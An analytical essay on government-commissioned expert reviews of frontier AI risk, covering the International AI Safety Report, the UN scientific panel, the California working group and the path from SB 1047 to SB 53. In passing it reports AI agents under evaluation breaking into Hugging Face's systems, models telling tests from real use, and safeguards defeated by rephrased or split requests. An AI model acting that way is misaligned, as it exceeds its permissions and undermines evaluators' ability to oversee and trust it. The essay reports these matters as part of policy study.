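# The functions of government-commissioned expert reviews of frontier AI risk

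## What a government-commissioned expert review is

A government-commissioned expert review is an assessment that a government, or a group of governments, requests from named outside experts, who sign it. Governments use such reviews on many subjects, including immigration and public health, usually when officials lack the knowledge to judge for themselves or ministers want others to take a public position before they do. Since 2022, governments have commissioned several on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The government or body that requests a review, and usually pays for it, is called its commissioner.

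A review can serve its commissioner in three ways. In conceptual use, it changes how officials understand a problem without settling any particular decision. In instrumental use, its findings change a particular decision. In symbolic use, it helps the commissioner politically, either by lending authority to a position the commissioner already holds (substantiating use) or by signalling, whatever the experts find, that the commissioner is competent and is acting (legitimising use). One review can serve several of these functions, and the commissioner may hope for one while the experts work towards another.

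The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, and it covers only risks that arise at the frontier of those capabilities. That frontier can move a long way while experts are still writing. In September 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that in government tests, the length of cyber tasks the leading models can reliably finish had doubled every five months since late 2024 (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). At that rate, the length would grow about fivefold during a year-long review.

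### The life of a review

Two reviews show how the process works. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments started at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, has had two full editions and documents most of the steps. The other review has barely begun, as the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's White House task force on AI, agreed only on 15 October 2026 to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

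The commissioner decides whether and when to commission a review. Legislators, companies and the press can push for one but cannot start it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice on the project's procedures, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work. The Super Intelligence Force made its decision to commission at its first official meeting, where, according to the White House, members discussed no new laws or rules.

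The next step is to write the terms of reference, which state what the reviewers must answer and what lies outside their task. This is probably the easiest stage at which to influence a review, because leaving a question out avoids having to dispute the answer later. The American task force named three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". It did not name job losses or the electricity costs of data centres, although both trouble American voters, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The White House left room for "other concerns". Reviewers can also change the scope themselves. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, and makes no specific policy recommendations.

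The choice of authors largely determines the range of views represented. For the *International AI Safety Report*, the UK government chose Bengio as chair, while more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of an Expert Advisory Panel that advises him. The pool of candidates is small. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI and sat on the advisory board of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce. In the American case, the people requesting the report overlap with those writing it. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, lists the venture capitalist David Sacks as an outside participant in the task force. He also co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which will write the report.

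The secretariat's staff organise the work and often help to draft the text. Of the fourteen secretariat members whom Bengio and colleagues name, nine came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and five from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The commissioner's employees therefore work closely with the authors, and how much this matters depends on details outsiders rarely see, such as who prepares the first draft of a summary. This arrangement creates a real risk of interference. When the German government appointed a commission on immigration in 2000, the Interior Ministry hosted and partly staffed the secretariat, and the commissioners had to fend off the ministry's attempts to shape their agenda and the contents of their report.

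Reviewers seldom gather new data. Bengio and colleagues describe their report as a synthesis of existing research, which gives influence to whoever produced that research, often the developers in the case of frontier AI. For example, they cite security analyses by AI companies for the claim that malicious actors now use AI tools in cyber operations. If a company declines to publish what it knows, a panel with no power to compel disclosure can do little about it.

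The experts have most control during drafting. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and they state that they jointly had full discretion over its content. Signing a review of this size means answering for it by name without necessarily agreeing with every sentence. According to their disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it, but the chair bears ultimate responsibility for it.

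Subject experts read early drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*. A consolidated draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to industry and civil society. Eighteen companies and other industry bodies commented on the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so developers had a say in an assessment of their own products. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate" and make the final decisions, and readers cannot tell from the published version which comments changed it. Under procedures published by the UK government, contributors should work towards consensus, and the text can include dissenting views where differences persist.

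The commissioner regains some control over the date and setting of publication. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, which their governments planned to showcase at a summit in India. Experts can also choose when to publish. The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the panel's members issued a first thematic brief in September, as an advance unedited version, while world leaders gathered in New York. The brief covered an incident only a few months old, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform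 for sharing AI models.

Take-up is what the commissioner does with the findings. The experts have little means of influencing it beyond their public standing, and a commissioner may not respond at all. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, did support the brief on the day it appeared, and on the same day 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The timing does not show that the brief influenced those governments, which had presumably negotiated their text beforehand.

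### What the definition leaves out

Several other kinds of document cover the same ground as a commissioned review and are easy to confuse with one. The closest is a government's own analysis. On 29 November 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, including the institute's belief, which it called highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Experts wrote the letter, but they work for the government they were briefing. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that the letter became public because the Prime Minister asked the institute to publish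 it.

The same institute also tests models. A test measures what a particular system does under particular conditions, so it is narrower than a review, which weighs evidence from many sources. The institute sees models before release under voluntary agreements, so its access depends on the developers and, it seems, on their home government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

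In a parliamentary inquiry, politicians set the questions and approve the conclusions, while experts give evidence as witnesses. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the opening session of one such inquiry, on 13 October 2026. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic testified first, followed by representatives of four AI developers, and then the AI Security Institute and senior officials. The same committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), produced by eleven members from three parties, lists the lack of statutory powers for access to models as one gap. Because such a committee exists to scrutinise the government, it can ask questions that a minister would not put into terms of reference.

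When a company pays for an audit, the client is the company rather than the government. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that independent auditors could report their findings to corporate boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Such an auditor checks one firm's practices and gives that firm the results first. A government might later rely on the audit without having commissioned it.

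### A hard case: the Frontier AI Taskforce

On 7 September 2023 the UK government published the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a team that the Prime Minister had asked to build up the state's ability to evaluate AI risk. The government's website labels it an "Independent report", but that label does not settle whether it is a commissioned expert review.

The label "government-commissioned expert review" does not fit the Taskforce's report. The report calls the Taskforce "a start-up inside government", and its background note places the Taskforce within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's most senior civil servant is accountable for the Taskforce's spending, ministers answer to Parliament for the Taskforce, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, reports to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State. The label has some support, since much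 of the staff had only just arrived from universities and AI laboratories, and the advisory board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment. But the board also included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, and it advised the team that wrote the report rather than writing it.

Most of the document concerns hiring, partnerships, computing resources and access to models during the Taskforce's first eleven weeks. It mentions that more capable systems could worsen cyber and biological threats, but only as the reason for having a taskforce, and it does not weigh evidence for this claim. The document therefore does not meet two parts of the definition, since insiders wrote it and it does not assess risk.

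"Independent" may have meant independent of AI companies here. The Taskforce argues that a "neutral third party" must develop safety evaluations, because otherwise the companies would be assessing their own systems. A government team can reasonably claim to be independent of the companies but not of the government, and a reader can't tell from the word alone which is meant. Three facts classify a document better than the label does: who employs the authors, to whom their chair reports, and whether they answer a question about risk. The Taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which now helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. That report still meets the definition, because outside experts control the text and answer for it.

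### The main cases

Five reviews supply most of the evidence on what commissioned reviews do, and the table adds the American commission of October 2026.

| Review | Commissioner | Authors | Date | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | UK government, on a mandate from the Bletchley summit | Yoshua Bengio (chair) and an international writing team | Interim version May 2024; full editions January 2025 and February 2026 | What can general-purpose AI do, what risks does it pose, and how can people manage them? |
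| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly | 40 experts; co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa | Preliminary report July 2026; first brief September 2026 | What does the evidence show about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts? |
| California Report on Frontier AI Policy | Governor Gavin Newsom | Working group under Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes | June 2025 | What principles should guide California's policy on frontier AI? |
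| Gladstone AI report | US State Department | Gladstone AI, a private company | March 2024 | What security risks does advanced AI pose, and what should the US government do? |
| French AI commission | Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne | Commission under Anne Bouverot and Philippe Aghion | March 2024 | What should France do about AI? |
| US science council report | Super Intelligence Force | President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Commissioned October 2026 | What are the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models? |

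Some of these fit the definition only loosely. The French commission studied AI in general, and frontier risk was one of its many topics. The UN panel is a standing body that will keep reporting, whereas the California working group had a single task.

The American report belongs in the table only provisionally. The government requested it, its subject fits the definition, and the President draws most of the council's members from outside the federal government. But it is not yet clear whether the members will sign the text as their own, and Sacks is on both sides of the request, which weakens the claim that the authors are outsiders.

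The task force must also write its own report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had formally adopted its charter. Stan counts the 120 days from the meeting where it did so, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027, although Hindustan Times notes that the task force's work could run longer. Its members are mostly serving officials, so this second report will be the government's own analysis, even if it draws heavily on the council's.

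## Informing understanding

The American scholar Carol Weiss gave the best-known account of conceptual use, in which a review changes how officials see a problem. She had worked extensively with the US government and knew how often researchers felt that officials ignored them.

### How research reaches government

Weiss's 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, as summarized on AcaWiki, sets out seven models of what it can mean for policymakers to use research. In the knowledge-driven model, basic research leads to applied research, then to development and application, simply because the knowledge exists. Weiss thought this was rare in the social sciences, whose findings seldom turn into a technology that others can copy. In the problem-solving model, officials agree on a goal but lack information they need, so they look up existing research or commission new work. In the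 interactive model, researchers are one group among many, including journalists, planners, politicians and lobbyists, who pool what they know to make sense of a problem.

Weiss's political and tactical models both describe symbolic use. In the political model, decision-makers have already taken a stand and use research to argue for it. In the tactical model, an agency supports research to deflect criticism or associates with famous academics to raise its prestige, so the findings hardly matter. The enlightenment model bears most on this section. In it, concepts and general ways of looking at things from many studies spread through the informed public and gradually shape how people think about an issue.

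In her last model, research is part of a society's intellectual life and is subject to the same fashions as policy. Public worries influence what funders pay for and therefore what researchers study. This fits frontier AI fairly well, since governments were already alarmed and excited by applications like ChatGPT when they commissioned a scientific report.

Weiss later used a shorter list of instrumental, conceptual, tactical and imposed uses, according to the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012). Imposed use occurs when a rule obliges officials to apply research, for example by making budget decisions depend on whether agencies have adopted programmes backed by evidence. Reviews of frontier AI are advisory, so imposed use hardly arises. Other scholars add symbolic or ritualistic use, in which organisations collect information with no real intention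 of taking it seriously.

Weiss thought direct use of research was rare because it requires many conditions to be met at once. There must be a well-defined decision that depends on information, people with the authority to make it, and someone who has identified what information is needed. The research must provide that information in terms that fit the choice, with clear and well-supported findings, while officials are still deliberating. Officials must understand the findings, and the findings must not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" to expect all this, and thought that studies with a direct effect mostly influenced narrow, low-level decisions.

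Evidence sometimes determines a government decision directly. The National Research Council mentions the US census, whose results determine by formula how many seats each state has in Congress. But it also gives an estimate that evidence-based programmes made up less than 0.2 per cent of non-military discretionary federal spending in 2011.

Weiss suspected that enlightenment was the most common route, largely because it needs none of her conditions. Carrie Conaway, a former research chief at the Massachusetts education department, quotes her remark from 1977 that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Weiss's argument is weak where it infers enlightenment from the rarity of direct use, which could also be rare because officials ignore most research or pick out whatever supports an opinion they already hold. William Gormley, a policy scholar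 whom the National Research Council quotes, thinks that when officials use science, they are more likely to be justifying an opinion than forming a new one.

Weiss thought slow diffusion was a common way for research to reach government, but not a good one. Wrong generalisations spread along with right ones, sensational studies crowd out careful ones, and advocates of almost any policy can find a result that supports it. She warned that the process may resemble "endarkenment" as much as enlightenment. Someone usually has a reason to check a study that officials commission for a particular decision, but probably nobody checks an idea that reaches a minister through newspapers and conversation.

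### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* meets few of the conditions for direct use. Its readers are about thirty governments with no shared decision to make, its findings are heavily hedged, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. If its content influences governments at all, it probably does so slowly, by informing their understanding of AI risk.

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the countries present agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to the chair's statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (UK government, 2023). An interim version was ready six months later, in May 2024, for the next summit, in Seoul. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented this version, which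 had contributions from 75 experts, as a snapshot of a field that was "not yet settled science".

The first full International AI Safety Report, which had 96 contributors, was already out of date when the UK government published it in January 2025. Writing had ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI had since released early test results for o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. In a note added at the front, Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, wrote that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought one of these results out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the report's risk assessment was written.

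Shorter updates then began to appear between editions. The first of these Key Updates, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), explained in October that the field moves too quickly for a yearly publication. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, made the same case. The UK government published a second update, on safeguards, in November. The second full edition followed in February 2026, with more than 100 contributors and evidence from before December 2025.

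Each full edition has one chapter on what general-purpose AI can do, one on its risks and one on how to manage them. The first chapter explains how developers build these systems and how capabilities may develop. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues present, rather than a single forecast, four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today's. They also stress the "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice.

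The chapter on risks sorts them by cause. Malicious use covers people using AI to do harm, through scams, cyberattacks or weapons. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended, such as false medical advice. They include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as effects on employment, come from wide adoption. The 2025 edition had sections on thirteen risks. The 2026 edition has eight, one of which is new and covers the risk that reliance on AI weakens people's ability to make their own informed choices.

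The organising idea for safeguards is defence-in-depth. Every known safeguard has weaknesses, so developers layer several in the hope that one will catch what another misses. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters to the finished product, and monitor how people use it after release. The last layer, outside the company, is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

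Some findings changed a good deal between editions, as the table shows.

| Subject | Interim version, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No clear evidence that AI helps attackers more than the internet does | In tests, one system sometimes planned weapons production better than experts with internet access; one company raised its risk rating from low to medium | Several developers added safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices |
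| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | AI can do tasks of low and medium complexity; state-sponsored groups are exploring its use | Criminal and state-associated groups actively use AI; in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software |
| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current systems lack the necessary capabilities | Same consensus, with modest advances towards those capabilities | Current systems still lack the capabilities, but more models can tell a test from real use |
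| Safeguards | Attackers can usually get round them with low to moderate effort | No combination of techniques fully resolves even well-established harms | Attacks have become harder, but rephrasing a request or splitting it up still sometimes works |
| Employment | Many people could lose jobs, though new jobs may offset the losses | Much the same, with new evidence of rapid adoption by individuals | No effect on total employment so far; some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers |

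The updates describe some of the changes between the last two columns. The November update names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the developers that strengthened their safeguards against biological weapons risks. It also reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time.

The authors initially found little evidence on biology and cyberattacks, but in under two years they were describing precautions already taken and attacks that had already happened. Their view of the pace of progress hardly changed. In 2024 they reported that experts expected anything from slow to extremely rapid advances, and in 2026 they still found both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration plausible. Every edition has also stated that current systems cannot escape human control, but the next may not, since the UN panel argued in its September 2026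 brief that key risk factors for loss of control had come together that year.

### Does it change what officials think?

The claim that the report informs understanding assumes that officials lack a shared understanding of frontier AI, that the report gives them one, that they read it, and that their thinking changes as a result. There is less evidence for each assumption than for the one before it.

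The UK government's summary of the 2023 Bletchley summit records agreement on the urgency of "establishing a shared international consensus", which implies that officials did not yet have one. The gap remained three years later. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters summary, includes the UN panel's finding that most countries, advanced economies among them, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Both bodies had a remedy to offer, so their statements deserve some caution, but it is hard to think of anyone who disputes them. A more serious difficulty is that a report can help governments understand the risks, but those that compete over AI may go on disagreeing about them however much they know.

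Officials in Beijing, Riyadh and Kyiv can read the same definitions and list of risks in the report, and experts nominated by their governments have commented on the drafts. Whether this amounts to a shared picture depends on whether such a picture can include disagreement. According to the first edition, some experts consider loss of control within several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood but take it seriously because the harm could be so great. Reporting this disagreement is still useful, because a minister who knows that specialists are divided is less likely to mistake one adviser's confidence for the view of the field.

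The advisory panel for the first edition of the report had a member from the US Department of Commerce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second edition, lists 29 nominating nations, and the United States is not among them. American officials can still read the report, but their government took no formal part in shaping its account of a technology that American companies lead.

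The best evidence on whether officials read the review comes from its drafting. Several members of the panel for the first edition held government posts, including Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office and Denise Wong of Singapore's media and technology regulator. The panel gave technical feedback, so its members must have read at least the parts they commented on. The panel therefore accounts for perhaps a few dozen careful readers in or near government, most of whom already knew a lot about AI.

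Most officials probably read little of these reviews. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI. The report's writers cut the executive summary from ten pages in 2025 to three in 2026, apparently because they expected readers to have little patience. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, shows some familiarity with the contents in his foreword to the second edition. He picks out "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises a set response if a model reaches a dangerous capability. He also says that the edition reviews the concentration of power, although none of its sections is about that subject.

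The last premise, that officials' thinking changes, matters most, and mentions of the report can seem to support it when they don't. Many of these mentions are statements of intent. In January 2025 the UK government announced that the findings would "inform crucial discussions" at the Paris summit the following month. Alistair Knott later said "that didn't happen" in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, a set of lecture slides from a New Zealand university. This is one academic's aside, and he gives no evidence for it on the slide, but the announcement doesn't show that the findings did inform the discussions. A year later, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) contained a similar promise about the summit in India. A minister's written statement to the UK Parliament says that every country at the Bletchley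 summit welcomed the report, but none of it had been written at that point.

Other mentions show that officials have at least passed the findings on. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a page on its industry department's website, summarises the report's second edition and adds that uncertainty about the pace of progress "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to manage the risks. Here the department has gone beyond citing a finding and drawn a practical conclusion from it, but it may already have believed in risk management. Showing that the report changed its view would require evidence of what the department thought in, say, 2023, and what changed its mind.

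A better sign of influence would be an idea that officials did not have before the report and used afterwards. The most promising candidate is the "evidence dilemma", a key finding of the first full edition. Policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while those who wait for firm evidence may act too late to protect anyone. In July 2026, according to Xinhua, the UN panel also warned governments that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. But Bengio brought the idea from the report to the panel, which he co-chairs, so its appearance there is little evidence that officials have adopted it.

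Officials also have other sources. The letter that Andy Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee came from the AI Security Institute, which helps run the report's secretariat. Outsiders cannot tell whether the report influenced the letter or the institute's own tests influenced both.

The evidence suggests that governments wanted a common account of frontier AI, that the report gave them a reasonable one, and that a small group of officials knows it well. The report could plausibly have changed how ministers or departments think, but this is unproven.

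### What spreads, and what goes stale

A think tank's summary of the second edition is a small example of the error Weiss warned about. The International Institute for Sustainable Development reported that the edition "recommends" layering several approaches to risk management and "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues describe these measures and what they can achieve, but say they make no specific policy recommendations. The mistake is understandable because a passage on a measure's benefits reads much like advice, but an official who knew the report only from this summary would believe that a hundred experts had endorsed a policy programme.

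Outdated findings are probably a bigger problem than misreported ones. Weiss described ideas that filter into officials' minds "over a span of time and much research", and findings about frontier AI do not stay true for that long. In May 2024, Bengio could fairly state in the interim version that there was no substantial evidence of AI automating sophisticated cyber tasks. An official who still believed this in 2026 would have been badly wrong. The updates reduce this problem for people who read them, but not for people who picked up the original finding in a briefing and never thought about where it came from.

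Concepts such as the evaluation gap and defence-in-depth will still help officials ask sensible questions when every test score in the 2026 edition is obsolete. If the report informs governments by slow diffusion, these concepts are likely to be its main contribution, and officials will need more recent sources for figures.

### Could anything count against the claim?

The claim that expert reviews inform officials' understanding faces an obvious objection: it fits every outcome, so it is hard to take seriously as a factual claim. If officials talk differently after a report, its defenders can credit the report, and if they don't, the defenders can say that ideas take time to filter through.

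The scholarship on research use offers some support for the complaint. Conaway accepts that conceptual use is much harder to observe and measure than direct use. The National Research Council goes further, noting that the types of use blur together, that researchers cannot observe officials' thinking, and that officials probably cannot say exactly how they used what they knew. Officials' views on frontier AI also have many other influences, which makes the effect of a review hard to isolate. An official who worried more about cyberattacks in 2026 than in 2024 may have been influenced by reading Bengio or by news of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

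The best reply is to drop the general claim and defend narrower, testable ones. If the report fills a gap in knowledge, governments without their own testing institute should rely on it more than the British government, which has one. If it changes priorities, official concern about a risk should rise after an edition appears, and not only after a new model or a serious incident. Outdated findings would also help trace the report's influence, because an official who repeats a figure from the 2025 edition long after it is out of date probably got it from the report, directly or indirectly.

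Interviews would help too, if the interviewer asked officials what they had believed before they read the report. Asking whether the report was useful would reveal little, since most people would say yes out of politeness.

None of these tests would precisely isolate the effect of one report, but each could produce evidence against its conceptual use. The evidence dilemma is a convenient first test because the idea is distinctive and can be dated. Its appearance in a finance ministry's budget paper, written by people with no connection to Bengio or his secretariat, would be much better evidence of the report's influence than its appearance at the UN.

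## Guiding policy

A review guides policy, in the strict sense of instrumental use, only if four conditions hold. Three condense Weiss's list: the decision is still open when the findings arrive, the decision-makers recognise that they lack knowledge they need, and the reviewers give them an answer they can act on. The fourth is that the decision differs from what it would have been without the review.

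Public records can usually show whether the first three conditions were met. Dates show whether a decision was open, officials often state what they want to know, and anyone can compare the advice with the choice officials faced. The fourth condition is the hardest to show because nobody can observe what would have happened without the experts, such as which law a legislature would have passed.

Similar wording in a review and a law is weak evidence that the review influenced the law. The lawmakers may have had the idea first, or they and the reviewers may have taken it from the same source. Lawmakers may also cite a review to lend authority to something they already intended to do, which is called substantiating use. A committee paper could quote the review in any of these cases, so a quotation alone doesn't show whether the review shaped the law.

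The timing and details of a provision are better evidence of a review's influence. If a provision is missing from every draft before the review, appears soon afterwards, and follows the reviewers' reasoning on a point that few others had raised, the review is probably its source. Comparison with a government that faced a similar choice without commissioning a review also helps. California is an unusually good case to study because it offers both kinds of evidence.

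### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024, the California Legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. According to an analysis of its successor by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations) in training. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offence, and 30% for a repeat offence.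 A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen these rules.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

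On the same day, his staff announced that Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes would help to supply that analysis. Newsom had asked them to help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Li is a computer scientist at Stanford, Cuéllar is a former justice of the state's supreme court who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Chayes is a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom also promised to keep working with the Legislature in its next session. Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity but said he looked forward to engaging with the working group.

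The decision was therefore open, and Newsom, who had the power to make it, had said in writing what he wanted to know. It is less certain that he really felt he lacked this knowledge. Early in his veto message, he points out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and missing evidence is a more comfortable reason for a veto than an industry's objections. Appointing experts can also be a way to delay a decision. But his motives matter less here than his commitment. After rejecting one bill for lack of expert analysis, he would have found it awkward to reject another that followed the analysis he had asked for.

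Governor Newsom's choice of experts made some recommendations more likely than others. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li had vocally opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up, World Labs, that had raised $230 million. A group she led was unlikely to recommend the same bill again.

### How the working group reached its advice

The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 17 June 2025. Nearly all of its 23 authors came from the three co-leads' own institutions. They wrote as individual scholars and state that they argue neither for nor against any particular legislation. They left out employment and the environmental effects of data centres because they read the Governor's request as limited to frontier models.

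Newsom had asked for an analysis of where AI was heading. The group did little original work on this and relied mainly on the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, to which several of the group's members had contributed. The group adopted that report's account of capabilities and risks, as well as its "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers risk acting either too early or too late.

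The working group responded to the dilemma by recommending policies that produce evidence. A legislature does not need to know how dangerous frontier models will become before it requires developers to disclose what they know. The advice suited politicians who disagreed about the size of the risk, since both sides could support finding out more. It was a different kind of answer from the one Newsom had asked for, but probably more useful, because nobody could have given him a reliable forecast.

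Bommasani and colleagues count case studies, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave as evidence, a broader definition than is usual in medicine, where the word often means randomised trials. Much of their argument rests on three lessons from history. Early design choices on the internet proved hard to reverse once people had built on them. Tobacco companies suppressed research on the harm their products did, which left consumers less able to make informed choices. Energy companies did not fully share their insights into climate change with policymakers, so outsiders had no good way to check what they were told. Shorter passages on pesticides, building codes and seat belts describe industries that continued to do well under regulation.

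Analogies with industries such as tobacco and oil can suggest a policy but cannot show that it would work for AI. Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. In response, the report says that it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, and that only time will show whether they keep their public promises. This reply is reasonable, and the case for disclosure does not depend on bad motives, because even an honest company knows things about its models that legislators don't.

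The group published its draft on 18 March 2025. It names 24 outside reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, and received more than 60 submissions through a public form. Universities, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of these. In response to the comments, the final version strengthens the critique of thresholds based only on computing power, discusses whether compulsory disclosure might violate the right to free speech, and considers protection for whistleblowers who are not employees.

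California's governor commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy on the day he vetoed an AI safety bill. The final version also added evidence that had appeared since the March draft. Anthropic had put extra safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI had written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. These additions strengthened the case for acting soon.

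### What the group recommended

Most of the advice concerns disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues name five areas in which the public knows too little about developers: how they acquire data, manage risk, secure their models against theft, and test before release, and what effects their products have afterwards. They rely on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that Bommasani helped to create. Developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about downstream impact.

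A company can disclose only what it knows, so the group also wants outsiders to examine models. It proposes a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for researchers who test a model in good faith, because companies' terms of service often forbid such work. It also identifies a gap in whistleblower law. Most protections apply to reports of illegal conduct, but a developer that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.

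An adverse event reporting system would collect accounts of harm after a model's release, much as existing systems do for vaccines and aircraft. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The group advises starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, since too many trivial reports can hide the important ones.

The last topic is which companies a law should cover. A legislature could draw the line by company size, training cost, the model's abilities or the number of people it affects. The authors suggest judging any such line by how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The computing power used in training has strengths by these standards, because developers can estimate it before training starts. But it is a poor guide to risk, so the authors would use it at most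 as a first filter. They also want the state to be able to change both the threshold and what it measures as the technology develops.

### From the report to SB 53

FastDemocracy's legislative tracker, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), shows that Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025 and that the state senate passed it on 28 May, three weeks before the experts' final report. The bill was modest at that stage. It protected whistleblowers and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and both ideas came from SB 1047.

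Wiener expanded the bill in July, the month after the report came out, to incorporate its findings, according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an article by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. The article suggests that the report may have given him the "green light". The new text required large developers to publish their safety protocols, report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Wiener told the Assembly committee that he had drawn on the working group's recommendations.

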